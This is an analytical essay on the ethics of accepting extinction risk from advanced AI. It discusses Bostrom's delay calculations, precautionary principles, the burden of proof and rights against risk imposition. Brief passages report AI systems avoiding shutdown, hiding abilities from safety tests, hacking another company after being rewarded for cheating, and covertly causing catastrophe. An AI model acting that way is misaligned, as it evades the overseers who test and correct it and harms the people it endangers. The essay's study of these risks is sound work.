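Waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to 32%, because another year of research would reduce it by only 1.6 percentage points, and 2.5% of people would die during that year. Since the launch would have a 68% chance of success, those deaths would reduce the average person's chance of reaching a long life by about 1.7 points, which cancels the gain. A fifth of the people alive at the start would have died during the 8.8 years of waiting.

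Bostrom also considers people who care less about years of life that are further in the future. If they discount the future by 3% a year, distant centuries count for little, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. The best delays also become longer. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

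Giving extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off usually favours an earlier launch. Old and sick people are likely to die during a delay, and poor people have less to lose if the launch goes wrong. With the extra weight, their interest in an early launch counts for more than the interest of the young and healthy in waiting.

One objection to this conclusion is that someone who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. On this view, the young have the most to lose, and the best delay is much longer. Bostrom rejects this, arguing that old age seems unattractive because of illness and loneliness, which AI might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

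He suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. Researchers could learn the most during the pause, because they would have the actual system to study. But he says that the models alone do not support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

### What another year is worth

The 97% figure depends on counting 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40 years. Few people value their lives this way. As Bostrom points out, most would refuse a coin toss that would double their remaining life on heads and kill them on tails. Someone who valued every year equally would have no reason to refuse.

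He therefore adds a model in which extra years gradually lose value, using a rate from studies in health economics. At that rate, a person would take the doubling gamble if she had a 60% chance of winning, and the best delays become only somewhat longer. But many people would want much better odds, which greatly reduces the total risk they would accept. Going from 40 years to 1,400 is a little more than five doublings (2<sup>5.13</sup> ≈ 35). A person who would accept a 40% risk of death for each doubling would accept a 93% risk for all of them together. If she would accept only 10% for each, the total falls to 42%, and at 1% it falls to 5%.

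A person who would accept only a 1% chance of immediate death to double her remaining life is not irrational. She may care more about the life she has, with its people and plans, than about centuries she can hardly imagine. So even among people who think only of themselves, the acceptable risk could range from a few per cent to more than 90%.

The size of the medical benefit is just as uncertain. No one has shown that superintelligent AI could stop ageing, or how soon the treatment would reach everyone. If it reached only a tenth of the population, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and a launch would still raise the average as long as the risk was below 77%. But nine in ten people would face that risk without gaining any extra years.

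Even when the treatment reaches everyone, some people can gain while others lose. If AI added 20 years to every life, a man with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to two thirds to have 30. A woman with 60 years left should accept no more than a quarter to have 80. A launch with a 50% risk would therefore be good for him and bad for her. Bostrom recognises such conflicts of interest, but averaging across the whole population resolves them by counting his gain against her loss.

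One reader of the paper illustrated the problem with a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of extinction could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In that case, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would be exactly as good as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost anyone would call the first option monstrous, yet the gamble is worse for anyone who cares whether humanity continues, because the first option leaves survivors.

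Bostrom answered that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, even if the outcomes are equally good. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes and not just to unequal chances. Both points are reasonable, but the first requires giving up the idea that only consequences matter. If it matters how people come to die, it also matters that the developers would be the ones putting them in danger. The reader replied that the more elaborate models have the same problem, since a launch can be the best choice under them too when the risk is as high as 32%.

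### Now or never

The case for accepting a high risk is strongest if superintelligence is the only way to obtain the benefits. Tom Houlden tests this for wealth in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024). Jones's first model assumes no economic growth once the AI is switched off. When Houlden lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another the AI is no longer worth switching on.

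Houlden also considers a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming the AI would bring growth of 30% a year. The added safety outweighs the loss from delay only if people keep gaining a lot from extra wealth and either discount the future very little or get the larger cut in risk.

Researchers might also slow ageing without superintelligence, using ordinary medicine or specialised AI that can do biology but could not take control of anything. If this gave people an even chance of reaching 1,400 years, they could expect 0.5 × 1,400 + 0.5 × 40 = 720 years without a launch. The highest risk worth taking would then fall from 97% to 49%.

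Bostrom accepts that medical progress would reduce the harm of waiting. If people were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would harm them no more than a delay of less than ten years does today. But he treats this as a variation on his main model and never estimates how likely it is. He thinks large gains are unlikely to come quickly, because treatments need long trials and take time to reach the whole world. This is a fair point about the next few years, but a weaker one about the next forty, which is how long the average person in his model has to wait.

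Economists and philosophers who make this calculation both treat everyone dying as the worst outcome. An AI could also leave people alive under a cruel and permanent tyranny, which might be worse than death, and including this possibility would lower the acceptable risk. But Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher chance of losing control of AI than of extinction. This supports his case only if the survivors would have lives worth living.

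### What people want besides more years

Olle Häggström finds the paper alarming. He objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper measures people's interests almost entirely by the length and quality of their own lives, when most people also want other things, such as a future for their grandchildren and for humanity. He suspects that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking for a chance to live to 1,000, would think the question mad rather than answer 95%, or even 1%.

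An advocate of the calculation could reply that such people are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism. He accepts some paternalism, but opposes the kind that offers people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone. He also criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

Bostrom does discuss people's concern for one another. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one to save their grandparents, and he expects the two wishes to roughly cancel out. The wishes can cancel out only between relatives who are already alive. If a woman hopes to have a child in ten years, or wants people to be reading and making music in a thousand years, nothing in the calculation offsets her preference.

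In the online discussion, Bostrom defended his choice by saying that a sound moral view might have several parts and that it is useful to work out what each implies. He did not claim that the person-affecting view was correct. He also observed that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. Another participant replied that countries plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

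The second half of that reply is convincing. A parent may spend more on this year's holiday than on her descendants in the year 2500 and still be unwilling to risk having none. Häggström accepts that Bostrom states the limits of his analysis openly, but worries that politicians and AI executives will remember only his conclusion.

### People who do not exist yet

Jones ends his first paper by admitting that his method treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. He notes that many people feel the two are not equivalent, and that this could justify more caution.

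In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that extinction is far worse than a catastrophe that leaves some survivors. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite. With eight billion people alive today, killing the last 1% would mean another 80 million deaths, a small addition to nearly eight billion. But the survivors could have rebuilt civilisation, and Earth may remain habitable for another billion years, so their deaths would also prevent almost all of human history.

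Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of future people is a further loss, beyond the deaths. Émile Torres, in *Human Extinction* (2023), separates the badness of going extinct, which includes the deaths and suffering, from the badness of there being no one afterwards. Some philosophers hold that only the deaths and suffering are bad. They would see nothing to regret if everyone freely decided to have no children and lived out a happy life, because people who never exist cannot be deprived of anything. Others think that the absence of future people, or of the art and knowledge they would have created, is bad in itself and may be much worse than the deaths.

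Someone who thinks extinction would be bad only because people would die can accept Bostrom's decision to leave future people out of his calculation, but may still reject the rest of it because she thinks it wrong to risk eight billion deaths for any number of extra years of life. For those who also count the loss of the future, the calculation leaves out most of what is at stake.

Bostrom used to emphasise that loss. His paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that if future people count equally, even a very long delay in developing technology is worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. He reckoned that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If humanity could last for a billion years, for example, a ten-million-year delay would take up only 1% of that time. By the same reasoning, a tiny reduction in risk can outweigh millions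 of present lives, which many people find hard to accept.

Even a more modest future changes the verdict. In the earlier case, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. If humanity will last for 10,000 years after surviving the launch, and the years spent waiting are worth nothing, the best delay rises from 8.8 years to 108, by which time nearly everyone alive today would be dead. The risk at launch falls from 32% to 0.2%.

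That assumes nothing else destroys humanity first. If other dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and a successful AI would remove them, the best delay would be about 64 years and the risk at launch about 2%. So someone who cares greatly about the future may still favour a fairly early launch if they think the world without advanced AI is very dangerous.

She also does not have to count future people equally. Suppose that people alive today would make the fairly small sacrifice of a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the same example, with no other dangers, they could then wait about 22 years instead of 8.8, and the risk of extinction at launch would be 16% instead of 32%.

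Concern for the future can also favour taking more risk. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI only makes people richer, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate. This is because the lower death rate lets the population grow faster forever, and the additional people count for more when the future is discounted less.

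To check whether faster population growth was the whole explanation, Jones also considered a world in which the same number of people are born each year. If AI doubled their lifespans, twice as many people would be alive at any time, and someone who counted all future lives equally would accept a risk of up to 50%. But this still assumes that lifespans would never increase without AI. If ordinary medicine would double them a century later than AI, then AI's only advantage over 10,000 years would be the extra people alive during that first century. They make up 0.5% of the total, so the highest acceptable risk would also be 0.5%.

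## Precaution when probabilities are unknown or tiny

Calculating an expected value requires a probability for each outcome, and nobody has reliable ones for advanced AI. Very small probabilities cause a different problem, because a large enough possible loss can outweigh everything else in the calculation, however unlikely it is. Philosophers and lawyers have therefore looked for rules for when to guard against a disaster before its odds are known.

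### Tiny chances of vast losses

Suppose releasing GPT-5 had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected death toll would be 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He thinks this figure deserves serious weight, but he won't condemn the release on that basis alone, because decision theorists disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

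The calculation gives stranger results when it includes future people. Bostrom cautiously estimates that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth in the future, so the same one-in-a-million risk means an expected loss of ten billion lives. Some of his estimates for a humanity that spreads through space are so large that even a risk of one in 10<sup>30</sup> would mean an expected loss of trillions. Crossing a street may be more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, so anyone who took the calculation literally would have to avoid most ordinary activities.

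In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman published a related problem in climate economics, the "dismal theorem". Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so they cannot rule out extreme warming. If the probability of ever-worse disasters falls more slowly than their harm grows, the expected loss is infinite, and people should give up almost anything now to protect their descendants.

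A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose an AI accident that kills 8,000 people has a probability of 1%, and an accident ten times as deadly is always a fifth as likely. Expected deaths then double with each tenfold increase in severity, from 80 for the smallest accident to 5,120 for one that kills all eight billion people. Extinction has a probability of less than one in a million, but it accounts for about half of the total expected deaths. If the possible death toll had no upper limit, the total would grow without limit.

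Weitzman recognised that a limit on the possible loss makes the answer finite. The answer then depends mostly on the size and probability of the worst case, which people know least about. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, one of which is that society cannot learn of the danger in time to act. Whether this condition holds for AI is one of the main points in dispute.

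The obvious solution, ignoring very small probabilities, also has a drawback, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each exchange looks favorable, but after 50,000 of them her chance of getting any extra life is about 2 in 10<sup>22</sup>.

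She could insist that the last ticket is better than the first, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. She could refuse one of the exchanges because a slightly lower probability outweighs any increase in the reward, however large, which they call timid. Or she could deny that a series of improvements must end in something better. All three options are hard to accept, but people can refuse a 5% chance of extinction without solving the paradox. It is mainly a problem for those who would justify any sacrifice today by a tiny reduction in the risk to an astronomically large future.

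Anyone who sets a limit on acceptable risk must also decide what the limit covers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept an extinction risk of up to 2%, which he calls his "Faust parameter", from AI development as a whole, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the total risk of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

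### Three precautionary rules

The precautionary principle allows or requires people to protect themselves against a serious threat before they know how probable it is. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Other versions are much more demanding. Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) opens with the complaint that people applaud the principle without being sure what it means.

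Gardiner starts from maximin, a rule that compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who always followed it would be absurdly timid, so he uses it only when

- people have no information about the probabilities, or none they can rely on;
- they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees; and
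- the other options could have results that they cannot accept.

He adds that the outcomes under comparison must be realistic.

A hiker with a dull sandwich finds an unfamiliar mushroom. She doesn't know how likely it is to be poisonous. It would taste only a little better than the sandwich, and it might kill her. Under Gardiner's rule, she should eat the sandwich. If she had no sandwich and were starving, the rule would not apply, because refusing the mushroom would no longer guarantee her an acceptable outcome.

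Sunstein proposes separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm. When a harm is irreversible, people should pay extra to keep their options open, by the same reasoning that gives waiting a quasi-option value. When a harm would be catastrophic, regulators should give special attention to the worst case even if they cannot say how likely it is. At a minimum, they should not neglect a disaster because it is improbable, and they should count the social disruption that would follow it. Sunstein also allows them to buy a margin of safety, as a homeowner buys insurance, and sometimes to eliminate the worst case. But they must count the cost of the precautions and any new dangers the precautions create.

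Henry Shue, a philosopher who writes on climate change, sets a different test. He thinks people should act promptly and stop arguing about the exact probability of harm when three criteria are met. First, the possible loss is massive. Second, people understand the mechanism that would cause it, and the conditions for that mechanism are building up. Third, prevention does not cost too much, given the size of the loss and the other important demands on resources.

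### Applying the rules to a new model

When a company is about to release a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its time), published estimates of the risk differ so much that Gardiner's requirement of unreliable probabilities seems easy to meet. In an article on climate change, Gardiner (2004) compares the situation to that of a coach who must say whether a fifteen-year-old athlete will reach the top of her sport. Even the best evidence at that age cannot settle the question, but it still supports a prediction.

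Someone may still object that a rough estimate is better than none. A person who is confident that the risk is between 1% and 20% knows something about it, and it isn't clear that she should reason as if she knew nothing. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) avoids this problem by arguing that precaution is better based on risk aversion, which gives worse outcomes extra weight even when people know the probabilities. For example, a homeowner may know exactly how often houses burn down and still sensibly pay more for insurance than her expected loss.

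Gardiner's requirement that people care little about further gains is much harder to meet. An office worker may care little about a slightly better assistant, but a patient who hopes AI will find a cure in time cares a great deal. The condition is more plausible for a single release than for AI as a whole, because the company can compare the new model with the one it already sells. The patient loses little if the company tests for three more months, unless an earlier release would bring the cure forward.

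People also disagree about which outcomes are unacceptable, though almost everyone includes human extinction. But if Bostrom's comparison with a dying patient is right, the cautious option may not guarantee an acceptable minimum either. That worry is weaker for people who care about what comes after them.

Shue's requirement of a known mechanism is easier to meet for some dangers than for others. It is easy to explain how a model might help a terrorist make a pathogen, but the mechanism behind an AI takeover is more speculative. In Häggström's account, a capable system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and developers do not know how to ensure that its goals match those of humans. He points to experiments in which existing models misbehaved despite their developers' efforts. These experiments support parts of this account, but nobody has observed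 the whole sequence.

Two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism argue in Breakthrough Journal that people who estimate the probability of extinction have paid too little attention to how it would happen. They discuss a 2025 study in which RAND Corporation researchers ruled out extinction by nuclear war, because there are too few usable warheads, but considered it plausible that an AI could kill everyone by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The critics ask why an AI that could take over factories to heat the planet could not also make more warheads.

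The critics conclude that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, because a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable even if humanity survived. This is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities of extinction, but it does little to weaken Shue's case for precaution, which requires only a massive loss, not extinction. The critics also deny that the AI agents that hacked Hugging Face had a will of their own. In their view, training had rewarded the agents for cheating, and OpenAI had disabled its usual safeguards and tested them in a poorly secured environment. Even if they are right, the agents still broke into another company's systems, and the critics accept that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

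Shue's test clearly supports more testing and better security, which cost little compared with a catastrophe. It gives less support to a permanent ban, which could deprive people of great benefits. If the size of the possible loss could justify any expense, the problem of tiny probabilities would return. Shue avoids this by requiring a mechanism that people understand, so a merely imagined disaster doesn't justify even a modest expense.

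### Does precaution forbid everything?

A ban on irreversible harm would forbid both deploying AI and delaying it, and strong versions of the precautionary principle have the same defect. Sunstein, who is well known for this objection, thinks people miss the problem because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

Gardiner's rule avoids this objection because it compares the options' worst cases. Even if AI could prevent every death from its first day, a six-month delay would lead to roughly 31 million deaths. If releasing the system could, at worst, kill all eight billion people, delay has the better worst case.

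This answer fails once someone imagines a worse result of delay, such as a reckless competitor using the six months to build a system that kills everyone. Both options then have the same worst case, so maximin cannot choose between them. Gardiner would sensibly ask whether this scenario is realistic. His rule doesn't require precise probabilities, but people need at least a rough idea of what is likely to answer that question.

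*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) reports a more technical objection from the philosopher Martin Peterson, who argues that the principle becomes incoherent as a decision rule once it is made precise. A rule that always prefers the option with the lower chance of catastrophe cannot also let a large benefit compensate for a tiny increase in that chance, yet people accept such trade-offs whenever they travel by car. This objection counts against giving precaution absolute priority, but it counts less against Shue's test, which considers the cost of prevention.

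Others doubt that precaution is a single rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues against Gardiner that a collection of precautionary practices from navigation matches people's intuitions better than his principle does. A sailor may carry spare equipment and also keep well away from rocks without having one rule for both. Similarly, an AI developer could limit who can use a model and keep the ability to withdraw it, whether or not it accepts maximin.

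### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They worried that the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, or combine, and release energy. If the nuclei released energy faster than the air lost it, the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that this would not happen.

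Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out a detailed version of the argument in a report dated August 1946. For a range of temperatures, they compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would produce with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Where they were uncertain, they chose the more dangerous assumption. In one calculation, they treated every collision between nitrogen nuclei as a reaction.

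The losses always exceeded the gains, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at its narrowest the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicists' explanation that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce such temperatures. Even with bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres, a further effect would drain energy from the reaction. The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they also said that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, so they called for more work.

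Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The company's technical report said that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and that understanding these risks would take further research. Häggström thinks the people in charge went ahead in both cases while a question about humanity's survival was still open.

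The comparison is complicated because the warning in the 1946 report came a year after the first test, and the report also considered much larger bombs. But Häggström's main point stands, because Teller had told a colleague in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when physicists had to extrapolate further from what they knew.

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 commentary, draws the opposite lesson. It praises the physicists for treating ignition as a hypothesis and investigating it until they had enough evidence to decide. It contrasts this with Amodei's warning that AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, which it says requires extraordinary evidence. The commentary argues that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable once extinction enters the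 calculation, although the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability.

That last point is correct, and it is a good reason to be wary of Häggström's figure of 8,000 deaths when the one in a million is itself a guess. But the history of the atomic bomb doesn't support the demand that those who fear a disaster must prove it likely. Nobody had extraordinary evidence that the bomb would ignite the air. The physicists who wanted to explode it looked for evidence that it wouldn't, and they could find it because they understood the relevant forces well. AI developers have no comparable calculation to show whether a powerful system will stay under control.

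Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when someone argues that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the main risk may be that the argument contains a mistake. Suppose a safety team puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand is badly flawed, and in those cases the real risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the team's figure. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of about six million tonnes of TNT. It released the energy of fifteen million, because a form of lithium they had assumed to be inert took part in the reaction.

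### The burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The 1998 Wingspread statement, written by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, puts that burden on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*). Häggström agrees, while Narayanan and Kapoor disagree.

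It makes practical sense to require evidence from the developer, which knows the system best, controls access to it, and profits from its release. A Homeland Security Newswire commentary notes that most people cannot assess advanced models and have to trust those who build them, and concludes that experts should be careful about announcing catastrophes. By the same reasoning, they should be careful about declaring a model safe.

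The main objection to Häggström's rule is that nobody can prove that something will never happen. His own criticism of safety tests strengthens this objection. He argues that a model might recognise a test and hide its abilities, so developers can rely on the result only if they already know that the model is honest. A sufficiently manipulative model could also influence the people testing it. If no test is reliable, no developer can meet the burden of proof, and the rule amounts to a halt. Häggström would probably accept that, but people who expect large benefits from AI will see it as a reason to reject the rule.

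Who must provide evidence and how strong it must be are separate questions. Developers could always be required to justify a release, with stronger evidence needed for more dangerous systems. A program that suggests recipes would need very little evidence, while one that can hack into power stations would need a great deal. Those who want a permanent ban should also have to meet a high standard, because a ban could cause many deaths too.

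Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, try to shift the burden of proof to optimists by asking them how humanity will survive. They consider four ways: scientists may be unable to build extremely powerful AI, governments may ban it, its goals may not lead it to destroy humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%. That falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance and rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance.

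The exercise is useful because it makes optimists state what they are relying on. But the result depends partly on how one divides the story into steps. A critic could instead list the steps that must all occur before AI destroys humanity, give each a 50% chance, and lower the probability of that outcome by adding more steps. Both sides should have to defend the probability they assign to each step, and neither gains a presumption in its favour through its choice of story.

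### Could safety work make the disaster worse?

Precaution might also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so if the friend gives it to her, the fall may kill her instead of breaking a bone.

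They argue that safety work may do the same for AI. If a serious failure is certain, more powerful systems fail more disastrously, and safety measures postpone the first failure until systems are more powerful, then the measures make the expected outcome worse. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

A natural reply is that good safety work could prevent the failure. Suppose that without safety work an accident is certain and would kill 100,000 people, while with it the accident might never happen but would kill ten million if it did. The safety work then saves lives on average only if it reduces the chance of the accident below 1%. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that safety can keep improving fast enough as the possible damage grows. Every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices, and preventing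 all harm requires precision that causing harm does not.

The argument may hold for safeguards on systems that grow more powerful forever. But developers could also reverse that growth. They can combine safety work with limits on how powerful their systems become, and the argument gives no reason to oppose that combination. It is an objection to safety measures that encourage developers to keep making their systems more powerful.

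It also assumes that the first accident will prevent worse ones. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If nobody can save the town or the city, letting the village be destroyed only adds 2,000 deaths. They reply that losing the village might lead the town to improve its defences, and that AI which seems safe may attract money and so hasten the final disaster. Whether safety work does harm therefore depends on how people respond to accidents.

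*AI Survival Stories* gives an example in which a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the disaster doesn't happen, nobody bans further development, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. Cappelen and colleagues cite the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident as evidence that accidents can change policy, since it injured nobody but badly damaged the prospects of nuclear power in the United States. But they also note that governments have banned neither cars, which kill more than a million people a year, nor the main sources of air pollution, which kills about seven million.

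They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing a particular accident certainly saves its victims, but may have a negligible effect on the chance of a ban. They recommend that campaigners and governments make better use of the accidents that do occur, and suggest that a near-accident might be enough to produce a ban. If so, developers can stop the system from destroying the city and then publish how close it came.

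## Rights, consent and justification to each person

Gas is leaking into the machine room of a chemical factory, and only one repairman knows how to stop it. If he goes in, he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion once the job is done. If the managers vent the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from the fumes. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and ten if they vent the gas, so a manager who cares only about expected deaths must send him in. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him, because the order might be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

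Many people would still want the repairman to go, but they would feel much better about it if he had volunteered. As with the taxi, the expected value leaves out who bears the risk and whether they chose it. Even if a developer showed that its new system would save more lives on average than it took, someone it could kill might still ask why she has to bear the danger.

### A right not to be put at risk

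Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend. The chamber is empty, and the friend never finds out. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called such cases pure risks, because nobody comes to harm. Smith (2024) argues in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that the man still seems to have infringed his friend's rights. No amount of amusement could justify what he did, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and the state could reasonably punish him.

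A right against any risk of harm would forbid ordinary activities such as driving a car or lighting a stove. Even making toast carries a tiny risk of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself violates them.

Nozick objected to limiting the right against being put at risk to risks above a certain probability, because a thief violates someone's rights by taking even a pin. A theory that sets no minimum size for losses that are sure to happen has no obvious reason to set a minimum probability for losses that might happen. Hansson agrees that a theory of rights gives no basis for deciding where the limit should be.

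A limit gives strange results wherever it is set. Suppose it is one in 500,000, and the man picks his gun at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. His chance of killing his friend is one in 600,000, which is below the limit, but he still shouldn't pull the trigger. Smith also discusses a man who can dump a poisonous chemical in a pond or in a river. Dumping it in the pond has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, while dumping it in the river has a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. The limit forbids the pond and allows the river, although dumping the chemical in the river will probably harm someone. An AI developer with hundreds of millions of users could make the same mistake if it considered only the risk to each user.

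The philosopher David McCarthy accepts that even making toast infringes the neighbour's rights, but thinks a good enough reason can outweigh them. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take a stranger's medicine without asking if nothing else will save her life. Smith replies that a right isn't worth much if a wish for toast outweighs it.

McCarthy also has to explain why making toast is acceptable and the game with 100,000 revolvers is not. Following a suggestion of Thomson's, he says that the man with the gun intends to impose a risk. But suppose the man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him toast if he plays the game on his friend. He now intends only to get the toast, not to impose a risk, yet his act is hardly better. AI developers can truthfully say that they don't want anyone to die, but the example suggests that this is a weak defence if they knowingly accept the danger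 for too small a reason.

Smith's own solution is to ask how much explanation the harm would need. If making toast killed a neighbour, people would look for a cause such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. A death from Russian roulette needs no such explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. Smith thinks people have a right against acts that could harm them without anything unusual happening.

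By this standard, the case against releasing a powerful AI system depends on how a disaster would happen. If developers had reliable ways to control the system, and it could escape only if several of them failed together, releasing it would be more like making toast. Häggström thinks developers have no such methods. If he is right, no special explanation would be needed if a capable system turned against humans, and releasing it would be closer to Russian roulette, even if the probability of disaster were low.

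Smith's test can seem to give probability too little weight. With enough revolvers, the game would be safer than a walk to the shops, yet by this test it would still infringe the friend's rights. Smith accepts that probability also matters, since a game with more revolvers may be less wrong than one with a single gun.

### Paying for the danger

Nozick also considered allowing risky acts as long as whoever performs them compensates anyone harmed. This works for a dented car, but a dead victim can't be compensated. A developer could instead pay people in advance, as some employers do for dangerous work. At $10 million per life, the American figure, paying eight billion people for a 1% risk of death would cost $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Some people would also refuse the money, and paying them anyway wouldn't mean they had agreed.

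Compensation also requires identifying the victims. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the thousand people exposed to it. The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so a court could identify all five victims. The second raises leukaemia cases from ten to fifteen, so the company responsible knows it made about five people ill, but not which five. The third raises lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, an increase that nobody can distinguish from chance.

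Many harms from AI would resemble the second and third chemicals. If a chatbot's bad advice slightly increased deaths from heart disease, doctors might never notice, and no family could prove the chatbot was to blame. A right to compensation would then protect people mainly against obvious accidents.

Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, finds serious practical problems with both limits and compensation. Holm concludes that the threat to ordinary life seems fatal to a right against risk, unless someone can adequately explain which level of risk matters morally.

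### A fair system of risks

Hansson keeps the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but he allows other considerations to override it. He works out when they do so step by step.

Requiring only that total benefits exceed total risks would let a factory poison its neighbours if customers elsewhere benefited enough. Requiring that each person gain from every risk she faces would stop nearly all traffic, because she gains nothing from most strangers' journeys. But she does gain from an arrangement that lets everyone drive, including her.

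People can also exchange different kinds of risk. Suppose one factory endangers its neighbours to make something they don't use, and a distant factory does the same to its own neighbours. If each group uses what the other's factory makes, both may be better off than with neither factory.

Hansson requires fairness as well as mutual advantage, because mutual advantage alone would allow a two-class society in which the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. On his final criterion, people may expose someone to a risk only within a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits her. A later version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), adds that such a system can be required to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability.

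Advanced AI does not easily meet these conditions. Almost any adult can learn to drive and so impose on others the risk they impose on her, but only a few companies can build the most powerful AI systems. A farmer with no internet might die in an AI catastrophe, but she can't expose the developers to a similar risk. She also doesn't benefit from their chatbots, though she might benefit from a medicine that AI helped to discover, if she could afford it.

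To justify AI to a person exposed to its risks, it is better to ask whether modern technology as a whole is better for her with AI than without it, and whether she gets a fair share of what AI adds, than to ask only whether she benefits from technology overall. A defender of AI could argue that she already benefits from the whole system, including vaccines and better seeds, and that AI is one more part of it. But if the system is defined broadly enough, this argument can excuse almost anything. The owner of a polluting factory could use it about his neighbours, because they also benefit from vaccines.

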